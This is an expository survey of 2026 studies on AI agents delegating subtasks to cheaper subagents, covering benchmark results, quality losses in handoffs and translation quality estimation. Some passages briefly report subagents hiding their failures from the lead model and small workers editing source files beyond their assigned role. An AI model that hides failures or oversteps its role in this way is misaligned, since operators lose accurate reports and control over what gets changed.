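Models differ widely in how often they start subagents. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model checked the answers against them. Eight models did the tasks in two harnesses. One was a plain loop without subagents. The other imitated the harness of Ramp, a finance software company, and let the lead model start subagents that could read files but not change them.

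| Lead model | Runs with at least one subagent | Subagents per task | Change in score from plain loop to Ramp harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | +2.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 69% | 2.3–3.2 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | +0.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | +1.3 |
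| Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | +0.9 |

(Where Benchek and colleagues give a range for a group of models, the table repeats the range.)

The models that delegated most did not improve the most. Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 used subagents heavily, but their scores barely changed. Only Grok 4.5's gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Benchek and colleagues conclude that frequent delegation is a trait of the model rather than something that raises scores.

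The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delegation, because the harnesses differ in other ways. The Ramp harness also blocks repeated tool calls and checks each call before running it, and either feature might explain Grok's improvement. Benchek and colleagues analysed 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. In 59% to 79% of failures, depending on the model, the main problem was faulty reasoning about information the model already had. Using subagents to read files wouldn't fix that, which may be why they didn't help more.

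The rates measure how often models delegate, not which workers they choose, but they still matter to an operator deciding how closely to check for downgrades. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Fable 5 in this harness would raise the share of runs with a subagent from about one in eight to nine in ten, and each subagent could run on a cheaper model.

The rates may not apply to other harnesses, which give the lead model different advice. Anthropic warns Claude Code's lead model that a subagent's mistakes arrive "in the same confident register as its findings", and adds, "When in doubt, don't spawn." Claude Code also has a tool that can run dozens of subagents from a script, but Anthropic tells the lead model to use it only if the user asks for work on that scale.

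### Whether models choose well

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten lead models on 400 tasks that they had to delegate. The lead model couldn't use tools or answer by itself, and it saw only part of the material for each task. It had to start subagents and pick a model for each from six small or inexpensive ones, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each of the six came with a description based on public information. The tasks were of eight types, such as downloading the right versions of files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey.

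The choice of lead model makes a large difference. With the same six helpers available, GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 out of 100 as lead model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, and the small model Qwen3-30B averaged 25.2. GPT-5 mini, the best of the helpers when working alone, averaged 24.4. The lead models' scores reflect more than skill at choosing helpers, because the lead model also had to divide up the task and combine the results.

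Gao and colleagues therefore had a language model read the record of each run and grade delegation separately, from 0 to 100. To score highly, a lead model had to:

- give each subagent a specific and necessary role that didn't overlap with the others;
- choose a model that suited the role and the descriptions of the available models;
- show that it had considered the description before assigning the work;
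- set a concrete subtask of manageable size.

GPT-5.4 had the best and most consistent scores on these process measures. A human annotator also graded a sample of the runs, and those grades had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the language model's delegation scores, which is reasonable agreement.

But human and machine graders could both be wrong about whether the choice was good, because they judged only whether a helper model looked suitable from its description. The grading didn't include giving the same subtask to the other five models and comparing the results, which would be needed to find out whether the choice was the best one. A lead model that always trusted an inaccurate description could therefore get a high score.

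A second experiment comes closer to measuring the value of a well-informed choice. Gao and colleagues collected records of earlier runs and used a language model to summarise how each helper had performed. They gave these summaries to the lead model, along with general workflows and short tips drawn from the same runs. GPT-5.4 improved on all four types of task tested, by between 0.25 and 6.46 points. Removing only the performance summaries lowered the average score by 2.5 points, compared with 1.75 for removing only the tips and 1.2 for removing only the workflows.

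This suggests that public descriptions leave out information a lead model needs. The effect is small, though. The largest drop, from 16.4 to 12.6 on finding the causes of software failures, equals about two tasks out of 50. The experience also came from runs on SwarmBench itself, so an agent doing unfamiliar work might gain less from it.

Experience from the wrong kind of task can lower a lead model's score. On broad web searches, Haiku 4.5 as lead model scored 19.1 without any material from earlier tasks, 23.6 with material from earlier web searches, and 11.4 with material from reading long documents. The summaries were only one part of that material, so they may not have caused the drop.

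In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a related decision, which is how to choose a working method for each task when the model stays the same. The six methods included answering immediately, reasoning step by step, and searching the web in a loop. Four models picked a method for each task without training or examples. The researchers compared the results with those from answering every question directly and from using a router trained on past results.

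GPT-5 scored 67.1% when it picked its own methods and 60.3% when it always answered directly. Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-30B scored lower when they picked their own methods than when they always answered directly. They chose the tool-using loop for 42% and 48% of tasks, respectively, even though many questions needed no tools. For both models, the trained router most often chose answering directly.

According to the paper's summary, self-selection always did worse than the trained router, but the paper's figures contradict this for GPT-5. With GPT-5, the router scored 64.2%, about three points lower than when the model made its own choices. That is a difference of roughly seven questions out of about 230, so GPT-5 and the router probably did about equally well.

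*Select-then-Solve* is only indirect evidence about choosing workers. It shows that a model able to use several methods can still choose badly among them, and that a weaker model may default to one method. Stronger lead models may well choose workers better too. But GPT-5 only had to predict which method would work best for itself. Choosing a worker is probably harder, because the lead model has to predict how a different model will perform, and that model may have been released after the lead model's training ended.

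### What may sway the choice

Direct instructions have the clearest effect. When Willison asked for cheaper models, the agent made a rule to use them. Cursor's staff explained in the thread about old models that naming a model in the prompt works because the lead model then passes that name in the call. Measured results also helped in the experiments with SwarmBench and *Agent-as-a-Router*.

The effect of general remarks about cost is less certain. Anthropic tells the lead model that the user "pays for agents you did not need" and pays again for work the lead model has to redo. A lead model might respond by starting fewer subagents, choosing cheaper ones, or doing neither. It can also save money without switching to a cheaper model. Park and colleagues replayed recorded runs as if each independent subtask had carried only the context it needed, with no change of model, and estimated savings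 of about 2% in the shortest runs and 30% in the longest.

How readily an agent chooses a cheaper model may depend on the price gap. Park and colleagues paid $2.20 per million new input tokens for GPT-6.1-Sol and $0.11 for GPT-6-Luna, a twentieth as much. Sonnet 5.5 cost half as much as Opus 5.5. A lead model trying to save money would gain much more from a downgrade in OpenAI's range, if it knew the prices.

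Labels may also influence the choice. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6-Terra as a "balanced agentic coding model for everyday work", which gives a lead model little help in deciding whether Terra can translate a contract into Japanese. The lead model might send Terra the job simply because translation sounds like everyday work. It might also favour model names that were common in its training data. That could explain why the Cursor user's subagents kept running on GPT-5.6 Sol, but so could a hidden rule in the harness.

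Researchers could test these ideas with a set-up like SwarmBench's. They could swap the descriptions of two helper models, leave everything else unchanged and count how often the lead model picks each one. If its choices followed the descriptions, it would be relying on their wording, whereas if they followed the names, it would be relying on what it had already learned about the models. Adding and removing prices would show how much they affect its choices.

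## What delegation does to the quality of the result

Handing part of a job to a cheaper model can make the result worse, leave it unchanged or improve it. Researchers measured all three outcomes in 2026, mostly on programming and research tasks that have a test or a known answer. The outcome depends a lot on which part of the job the cheaper model gets.

### Delegating the legwork

In Gu and Lin's harness, Delegent, the lead model always writes the final code or answer. Their main lead model was GPT-6.1-Sol. They tried two worker models: the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, which needs a workstation, and the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM5, which fits on a laptop. Neither worker could have replaced the lead model. On 30 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, Qwen3.8 solved five alone and MiniCPM5 solved none.

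The lead model gets a short instruction on what to delegate. Workers should investigate (find the code behind a problem, write a script that reproduces a bug) and verify (run the tests and report failures). The lead model should make the code changes itself. It should ask for reports of at most 150 words, with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages, and check a fact before basing a fix on it. On a typical DeepSWE task, the 27B workers made about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. Nearly all the files they wrote were throwaway scripts. The 2B workers kept to their role less reliably and edited the program's source files in 9 of 50 runs.

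The table shows how many tasks each system solved. The figures in brackets are the lead model's cost as a share of its cost without the small worker.

| Tasks | Lead model alone | With 27B worker | With 2B worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50) | 46 | 46 (44%) | 47 (53%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (75) | 63 | 63 (37%) | 62 (44%) |
| DeepSWE (50) | 29 | 29 (33%) | 30 (34%) |
| Search questions (694) | 663 | 663 (41%) | not tested |

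An operator who rented the 27B model through an API would still pay only 38% of the original price on DeepSWE, but the median task took 38 minutes instead of 25.

The label "alone" is slightly misleading because even without Delegent, GPT-6.1-Sol started subagents on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, and those subagents also ran on GPT-6.1-Sol. The programming comparison is therefore close to the case operators worry about, in which a harness replaces strong subagents with weak ones.

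But Gu and Lin changed the instruction at the same time as the workers. They also ran DeepSWE with the instruction and GPT-6.1-Sol as the worker, and solved 34 tasks. With the same instruction, the systems with small workers solved four or five fewer. Without the instruction, the lead model solved 28 tasks with the 27B worker and 22 with the 2B worker. The instruction may therefore have improved the system about as much as the weaker workers harmed it.

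The lead model's habits matter too. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 34 of the 50 tasks alone and an average of 38 with the small workers. It wrote briefs of about 130 words, compared with 45 for GPT-6.1-Sol, and mostly used its workers to learn about the code before editing it. It also delegated less, so its charges fell only to 69%. Gu and Lin claim only that delegation doesn't reduce performance, not that it improves it.

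### How much "no loss" proves

Two equal scores on a small benchmark are weak evidence that two systems are equally good. Suppose both systems solve a share $p$ of $n$ tasks. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For DeepSWE, $p$ = 29/50 = 0.58 and $n$ = 50, which gives a margin of 19 percentage points. Delegation could lower or raise the solve rate by that much, and a tie at 29 would still be unsurprising. Combining the three programming benchmarks reduces the margin to about 9 points, with the lead model solving 138 of 175 tasks alone and 138 with the 27B worker.

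The search result is much stronger, with a margin of 2.2 points. But the lead model alone answered 663 of 694 questions correctly and got 31 wrong, so a loss of 2.2 points would add about 15 wrong answers. An operator therefore can't rule out an increase of roughly half in the number of wrong answers.

Without the instruction, the result fell from 29 to 22 out of 50 tasks. That is a drop of 14 percentage points, which is also within the margin of error. The drop is a reason to be careful about what a weak worker gets to do, but 50 tasks are too few to establish that the instruction prevents a loss.

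Both systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more informative. Tasks that both solved or both failed say nothing about which system is better. What matters is the number $b$ that only the lead model alone solved and the number $c$ that only the delegating system solved. When $b$ and $c$ are equal, the margin is roughly

$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If five DeepSWE tasks changed in each direction, leaving the totals tied, the margin of error shrinks from 19 points to 12. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, about 24 tasks would have different outcomes and the margin would still be 19 points. The totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction. On the search questions, the scores for the separate question sets show that at least six and at most 62 answers changed between right and wrong, so the paired margin is between 0.7 and 2.2 points.

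Some of the changed outcomes would occur without delegation, because agents behave differently from run to run. Running each task several times would reduce that noise.

### Delegating parts of the product

Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, let the worker do more of the actual work. Their method first measures what the cheap model is good at. Both models complete a few sample jobs alone. A language model then labels every step of the records with a recurring subtask, such as writing server code or testing, and a second prompt has a language model grade each model's work on each subtask from 0 to 10. (The formulas below divide these grades by 10.)

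For each subtask $k$, the saving from delegation depends on the average costs $\bar c$ of the worker $W$ and the lead $L$. The risk combines the average drop in quality $\bar g_k$ with the worst drop on any sample job, $g_k^{\max}$, counting only jobs where both models did the subtask:

$$\text{Sav}_k = 1-\frac{\bar c_{W,k}}{\bar c_{L,k}} \qquad\quad \text{Risk}_k = (1-\rho)\,\bar g_k+\rho\, g_k^{\max}$$

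Negative drops count as zero. Arya and Jain set $\rho$ to 0.5, which gives the average and the worst case equal weight. The operator then picks a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and a higher number favours saving money:

$$D_k(\delta)=\delta\,\text{Sav}_k-(1-\delta)\,\text{Risk}_k$$

The lead model's prompt marks a subtask "delegate" if its $D_k$ is at least 0.15 and "keep" if it is −0.15 or lower. Subtasks in between are marked "conditional", and the lead model decides whether to delegate them.

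For example, server code jobs in the sample cost $0.117 each with the lead model and $0.027 with the worker, so the saving is 1 − 0.027/0.117 = 0.77. Quality dropped by 0.24 on average and by 0.45 at worst, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.345.

| $\delta$ | $\delta\,\text{Sav}$ | $(1-\delta)\,\text{Risk}$ | $D$ | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.077 | 0.311 | −0.23 | keep |
| 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.207 | 0.10 | conditional |
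| 0.75 | 0.578 | 0.086 | 0.49 | delegate |

Regardless of the formula, the lead model always keeps coordination work, such as planning and finishing up, and a subtask with unreliable grades stays conditional.

Arya and Jain tested the method on ViBench, where one agent builds a web application from a written specification and another tests it in a browser. The lead model was GLM 5.2 and the worker was MiniMax M3. On ten applications that the researchers had not used for profiling, the lead model alone scored 70.2 at $0.83 per application. With delegation at $\delta$ = 0.75, the score rose to 78.5 and the cost fell to $0.67. Choosing the better single model for each application in hindsight would have scored only 71.0. The researchers suspect that delegation helps by keeping clutter out of the lead model's context.

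The profile explains only part of the improvement. Letting the lead model delegate freely, without a profile, already raised the score to 75.6. At $\delta$ = 0.75, the quality grades hardly affect which subtasks are marked "delegate". The risk cannot exceed 1, so any subtask that saves at least 54% is marked "delegate" however badly the worker does it, and every subtask on ViBench saved at least 61%. The best-scoring policy was in effect to delegate everything except coordination and one subtask with unreliable grades.

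The results are also noisy. At $\delta$ = 0.10, the lead model delegated about as often as it did without a profile (10 times compared with 12, over 30 builds) but scored 65.4, ten points lower. On the five applications used for profiling, the same cautious setting was 12 points ahead.

A second pair, with GPT-6.1 Sol leading the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, scored 88.2 on ViBench, 5.2 points below Sol alone, at 37% of the cost. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the pair passed 60.9% of task runs, compared with 54.3% for Sol alone. Neither result is precise, because Arya and Jain ran the pair on ViBench only once and the Terminal-Bench difference is three runs out of 46. Together, though, the results suggest that an operator can't assume a pair that works well on one kind of job will work well on another.

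*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages of a programming job more cleanly. Its agents had to rebuild 200 programs from the documentation and a working copy whose code they could not see. The lead model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delegated either one stage (exploring and planning, writing code, or testing) or all three. The workers ran on Sol or on Luna, which costs a twentieth as much for new input. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three runs. Sol working alone under the same guidance scored 57.7.

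| What the workers did | Sol workers | Luna workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring and planning | 63.4 | 60.1 | −3.3 |
| Writing code | 59.6 | 56.4 | −3.2 |
| Testing | 60.0 | 58.7 | −1.3 |
| All of these | 63.1 | 56.9 | −6.2 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that cheap models are worth using for planning but not for writing code, because a team with Luna planners scores higher than Sol alone, while a team with Luna coders scores slightly lower. Comparing a team with Sol alone is right for someone deciding whether to add workers. For an operator who expected Sol to do everything, the relevant comparison is between Luna workers and Sol workers, and Luna scored lower at every stage. A team with Luna workers can therefore beat Sol alone and still do worse than the all-Sol team the operator thought they were paying for.

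The advantage of planning comes partly from the task, because the agents had to discover what each program did before they could copy it. On a smaller benchmark that supplied the file layout and an outline of the code, workers were most useful for writing code.

### Where quality gets lost

Delegation can lower accuracy even when the worker is as capable as the lead model. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, used the same model in both roles and asked for facts such as the publication years of five books. When the facts were too recent to be in the model's training data, an agent got 75% of the answers right by searching the web itself and 66% when it had to pass each question to a subagent. On older facts, which the lead model often knew already, accuracy was 77% either way. These averages cover four models and four kinds of fact, and delegation did better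 than direct search in about a third of the combinations. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on national growth rates for 2025, where accuracy fell from 89% to 35%.

Some of this damage began in the brief, where lead models added details they had guessed. One lead model needed the publication year of *The Calamity Club*, a new novel, but asked its subagent for the release year of a film with that title. The subagent had no information showing that the question was about a book.

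*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the brief is merely vague. A Claude model worked through a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result, and the researchers planted one fault near the start. When the instruction for a step was ambiguous, the final answer was right in 30% of 30 trials (95% interval 13% to 47%). When a tool failed, the model noticed, did the calculation itself and always reached the right answer. It never recovered from corrupted context or from conflicting results from earlier steps. Retrying didn't help, because the second attempt started from the same bad information.

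In a later test, Chen and colleagues gave the model a correct value from before the fault and permission to fix mistakes. It recovered from 67% of the hidden faults, compared with 8% when it had permission but not the value. A lead model that includes known-good figures in a brief therefore gives the worker a chance to notice an error. The experiment used a single model to imitate a team doing simple arithmetic, so the percentages show which faults are hard to recover from but not how often they occur in practice.

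Missing context also hurt results in experiments on real software bugs. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When a strong model began and a cheap one finished with access to the strong model's full record, the cheap model recovered 50% of the quality gap between the two models in the Claude family and 79% in the GPT family. With only the edited files, it recovered 28% and 53%. A brief that leaves out what the lead model has learned could do similar harm.

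A record can do harm when a cheap model hands work to a strong one. After reading everything the cheap model had written, the strong model recovered only 47% of the gap for the Claude pair and 36% for the GPT pair. Ganz and colleagues also replaced the record with a summary by the cheap model, much like a subagent's report. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 40% of the gap with Luna's summary and 84% with the edited files and no summary. For the Claude pair, the summary made almost no difference. Sol may have relied on Luna's account of the problem and stopped looking for a better one, but the experiment doesn't show why the summary hurt.

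Trusting an early answer is also common in teams of equally capable agents. In *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026), up to 16 subagents running the same model researched difficult questions and posted their findings on a shared board. When every agent could read the board and the first answer posted was wrong, the team gave that answer as its final one in 32.2% of runs. The rate fell to 22.3% when some agents had to search without reading the board.

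Subagents' reports can also leave out failures. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' runs, a subagent could not open the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the lead model kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In another run, a subagent gave the right year for a novel, but the lead model overruled it from memory. Asking subagents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

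A lead model can catch a bad report only if it checks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents. One of its categories covers an agent that never tests another's claim, and another covers an agent that "treats a peer's report of evidence as the evidence". Yoon and colleagues' full system gives a final answer only after one of the searching agents and a separate reviewer have both confirmed it. It answered 82.6% of 830 questions correctly, compared with 76.6% without the checks.

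Part of that gain comes from doing more work. The system without checks used less than a quarter of the tokens, and a majority vote over three of its runs reached 79.9%, still with fewer tokens than one run of the full system. In earlier runs with GPT-5, where the checks were optional, answers with both confirmations were right 86.4% of the time, and answers with neither were right 35.3% of the time. Easy answers are probably easier to confirm, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the checks. Still, in 58% of the questions that GPT-5 got wrong, the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's records, so better checking might have corrected some of those errors.

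Having a cheap model check the work can make the result worse. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Jev to approve or reject finished spreadsheets. Jev is a specialised model that chooses quickly between fixed options. The weakest of six lead models improved from 60.0% to 66.4% on 280 tasks, but the other five got worse, and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one case, Sol had correctly left some cells blank, but after Jev rejected the spreadsheet, Sol filled them with the word "Keep", which made the answer wrong.

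A weak model early in a process can also create extra work for a strong model later. *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a World Economic Forum article by Teo, describes a test of four set-ups on 44 supplier invoices. In one set-up, a cheaper model read the documents and an expensive model did the reasoning. This set-up used about 68% more computation per invoice because the expensive model had to clean up badly extracted text before starting on the problem. Teo gives no accuracy figure for it, so the only measured harm is the extra computation.

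In the invoice test, the most expensive set-up, which used premium models for both roles, resolved 40 of the 44 invoices. A budget version resolved 42, and a mid-priced one resolved all 44. Teo warns that the sample is too small to rank the set-ups.

Repairing a worker's failed attempt can cost more than discarding it. In Ganz and colleagues' Claude experiments, a task cost an average of $0.72 when the strong model did it all. Letting the strong model continue from the cheap model's full record cost $1.61 and solved 69.2% of tasks. Throwing away the cheap model's work and starting again cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and solved 79.2%. (The GPT pair was different: continuing was cheaper than starting again, but it still solved fewer tasks.)

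### When delegation is harmless

Delegation seems safest when the worker finds facts, the lead model can check them quickly, and the lead model produces the final result. Under those conditions, even a 2B worker did no detectable harm in Gu and Lin's tests. The lead model can verify a line number or a quotation in a moment and keep a wrong one out of the finished work.

The risk is greater when the worker's output goes directly into the product. Arya and Jain's first pair of models still produced good results this way, but the lead model had plenty of room to improve, and the researchers had prompted it to verify everything the worker returned. With a stronger lead model, the combined system cost less but produced worse results.

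Most of the work in a translation job is writing the translation itself. A lead model could safely ask a subagent to find how a technical term was translated in a client's earlier documents, because the subagent can quote the line. If the subagent translates 500 segments, it has no similar way to show that they are right, so the lead model would have to read them all. At GPT-6.1-Sol's prices, reading a source text and a translation of equal length costs $4 per million source tokens, while translating the text costs $12, excluding any reasoning. A full review would therefore cost a third as much as having the lead model do the translation, even before any corrections, which gives a lead model under pressure to save money a reason to skip it.

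Whether a failure is visible also matters, because the lead model acts on a crashed tool or a failed test but not on a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. When a failure is found, Ganz and colleagues' results suggest it is better to give the strong model the original task again, without the worker's account of it.

None of these benchmarks covers everything the agents produced. The programming benchmarks run a set of tests on the finished code, ViBench carries out planned actions in a browser, and the search benchmarks score only the final answer. If a worker introduced a defect in code that no test reaches, the score would stay the same. In Delegent, the lead model's own test runs on DeepSWE fell from about eight per task to one or two because the workers took over most of the testing. If a worker wrongly reported that an untested feature was fine, the benchmark would probably not reveal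 it.

The problem is worse for work without tests. Suppose a worker translates 1,200 of the 4,000 segments in a file and makes serious mistakes in 60 more of them (5%) than the lead model would have. The share of correct segments in the whole file falls by only 1.5 percentage points. A client who reads one of those 60 segments may notice the problem before anyone who looks only at the average.

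## Scoring a translation without a reference

An operator can find those 60 segments by scoring every translation with quality estimation (QE), so no one has to read all 4,000. The translation cascade used QE to pick segments for its larger model. QE doesn't need a human reference translation, which an operator who is paying for a translation rarely has.

Translation is a useful example of how to check delegated work. The output comes in many small units, so an auditor can score each one and redo only the bad ones. The buyer often can't read the target language, and fluent text can hide serious errors. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), a paper on a family of translation models, analyzes 5,000 real-world translations by an earlier model in the family. An automatic judge found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them, and omissions or additions in 21.2%.

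Researchers also have far more human judgements of translations than of most other work. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs competitions in which people rate the output of many systems. The instructions for WMT26 (2026) link to human ratings from every year since 2008. The early ratings only rank translations, but those from 2020 onwards include marked errors.

### How people mark errors

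The most detailed standard for human evaluation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). As Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) describe, annotators mark each stretch of text that contains an error, called an error span, and give the error a category and a severity. The two main categories are accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions and additions, and fluency, which covers grammar, spelling and punctuation. Other categories cover terminology, style and local conventions.

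The score follows from the marks. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a minor error generally costs 1 point and a major error 5:

$$\text{MQM} = -(n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}})$$

An invented manual contains these two sentences: "Turn off the pump before cleaning the filter. Do not run it dry for more than 15 minutes." A cheap model translates them into Spanish as "Apague la bomba antes de limpiar la filtro. No la haga funcionar en seco durante más de 50 minutos."

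| Marked text | What is wrong | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| la filtro | *Filtro* is masculine, so it should be *el filtro* | Fluency | Minor | −1 |
| 50 | The source has 15 | Accuracy | Major | −5 |

The translation scores −6. A Spanish speaker who saw only the translation would notice the first error but miss the second, which could destroy the pump. Six minor grammar errors would also score −6 without endangering the pump, so an operator with safety-critical text should look at the major errors separately.

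MQM takes a lot of annotators' time. WMT25 used it for only two of its 16 language pairs and a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), for the rest. In ESA, annotators mark error spans and their severities but not categories, then score the translation on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In WMT26, annotators also saw three systems' translations of the same text side by side.

People often disagree about these scores. Tencent's team had ten annotators rate 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. On average, the ten scores for a translation had a standard deviation of 15.57 points. A QE system that differs from one human rater by 10 points may therefore be no less accurate than a second rater.

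### How QE systems imitate the annotators

The older approach trains a model to predict the human score directly. CometKiwi, which won WMT's quality estimation competition in 2022, passes the source and the translation through an encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers. A final layer turns those lists into a single score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its scores closer to the ones people gave the same translations.

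MetricX-25, a more recent system of this type, is the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 language model, trained further on human ratings from 2015 to 2023. It takes the source, the translation, a reference if there is one, and a label for the kind of human score to predict. Like the earlier system, it returns one number, so an auditor can't learn from either score what is wrong with a low-scoring segment.

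Other systems mark the errors. xCOMET, from 2024, returns both a score and a set of error spans with severities. GemSpanEval, from 2025, is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on WMT's MQM annotations. It lists the errors it finds, and if the faulty words occur twice in a segment, it quotes enough neighbouring words to identify the right occurrence. Both systems work with or without a reference.

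A third approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source, the translation and instructions for judging them. GEMBA-MQM did this with GPT models in 2023 and listed errors by category and severity, without training on human ratings. Its successor, GEMBA-v2, scores each segment ten times and combines the results to reduce random variation.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) splits the scoring into three passes, all run on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The accuracy pass reads the source and the translation, the fluency pass reads only the translated segment, and the consistency pass reads the whole translated document. Each error gets a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score is the negative sum of its errors' severities. In the pump manual, the fluency pass could catch "la filtro", but only the accuracy pass could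 catch the wrong number.

The consistency pass is meant to catch inconsistencies between segments, which delegation makes more likely. If two subagents each translate half of a manual, one may call the pump *bomba* and the other *electrobomba*. Each segment is correct by itself, so a system that scores segments separately will find nothing wrong. In practice, the pass changed only about 10% of the scores and 0.7% of the decisions about whether a segment was free of errors. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in keeping track of recurring terms across a long document.

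### Rating a whole system and rating one segment

A QE system can be good at comparing two translation models and bad at judging individual translations. System-level agreement measures the first ability. WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares the conclusions that human scores and automatic scores support about each pair of translation systems. For $N$ translation systems,

$$\text{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\big|p^{\,h}_{ij}-p^{\,m}_{ij}\big|\Big)$$

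where $p^{\,h}_{ij}$ is the p-value of a test, on the human scores, of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$, and $p^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same for the automatic scores. A QE system gets full marks for a pair if it supports the same conclusion as the human ratings with the same confidence.

Segment-level agreement concerns different translations of the same source segment. WMT25 measured how often an automatic system put two translations in the same order as a human rater, with credit for recognising ties. WMT26 used Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, introduced. For each pair of translations $a$ and $b$ of one segment, it takes the difference in automatic scores and the difference in human scores, and then correlates the two across all pairs:

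$$\text{PDP} = \operatorname{corr}\big(m_a-m_b,\; h_a-h_b\big)$$

System-level agreement is easier to achieve because errors in individual scores partly cancel out. If a QE system misjudges each segment by a random 15 points or so, its average over 1,200 segments will be off by only about $15/\sqrt{1200} \approx 0.4$ points. The same system could tell which of two models is better overall and be nearly useless for deciding whether to redo segment 2,317. (Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every score, such as a preference for literal translations.)

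Averaging scores can help an auditor tell whether a subagent's block of 500 segments is worse than the rest. Deciding which of those segments to replace, or checking a subtask that produced only one paragraph, requires accurate scores for individual segments.

### What the competitions found

In WMT25, the two kinds of agreement gave very different rankings. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

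| Scoring system | What it reads | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Source and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free version | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
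| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best of about 45 scoring systems at ranking translation systems. On individual segments it did worse than chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. It also did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, which the organisers included as a control because it doesn't use the source. CometKiwi did worse than the control both at ranking systems and on individual segments. Without the source, the control can't detect that 15 minutes has become 50, so an auditor had little reason to trust GPT-4.1 or CometKiwi on a single segment when both did worse.

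Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well chrF did and could not fully explain it. They point out that the organisers had chosen difficult texts, that the segments were whole paragraphs, and that the languages varied more than in earlier years.

Locating errors was harder still. GemSpanEval had the best average F1 score among the competing systems, at 13.5%. F1 combines the share of the system's marked text that a human annotator also marked (about 28% for GemSpanEval) with the share of the annotator's marked text that the system found (about 11%). A second human annotator scored 47.5%.

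Human scores varied widely around the average. The second annotator scored 93% in English to Maasai, where whole segments were often wrong, but only 12% in English to Japanese, where the best automatic system scored 10%. When translations are good, even people rarely agree on exactly which words are wrong.

The averaging method also matters when comparing published figures. AIP, a system built on OpenAI's reasoning models, scored 11.6% when Lavie and colleagues pooled all the text and 30.3% when they averaged segment by segment. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that the second method gives every segment equal weight, however many errors it contains, so it can inflate the scores of systems that miss many errors.

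By WMT26, general-purpose models had overtaken the older systems on individual segments too. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from the WMT26 findings for eight language pairs, including Czech-to-German and English-to-Northern Sámi.

| Scoring system | Uses a reference | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
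| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

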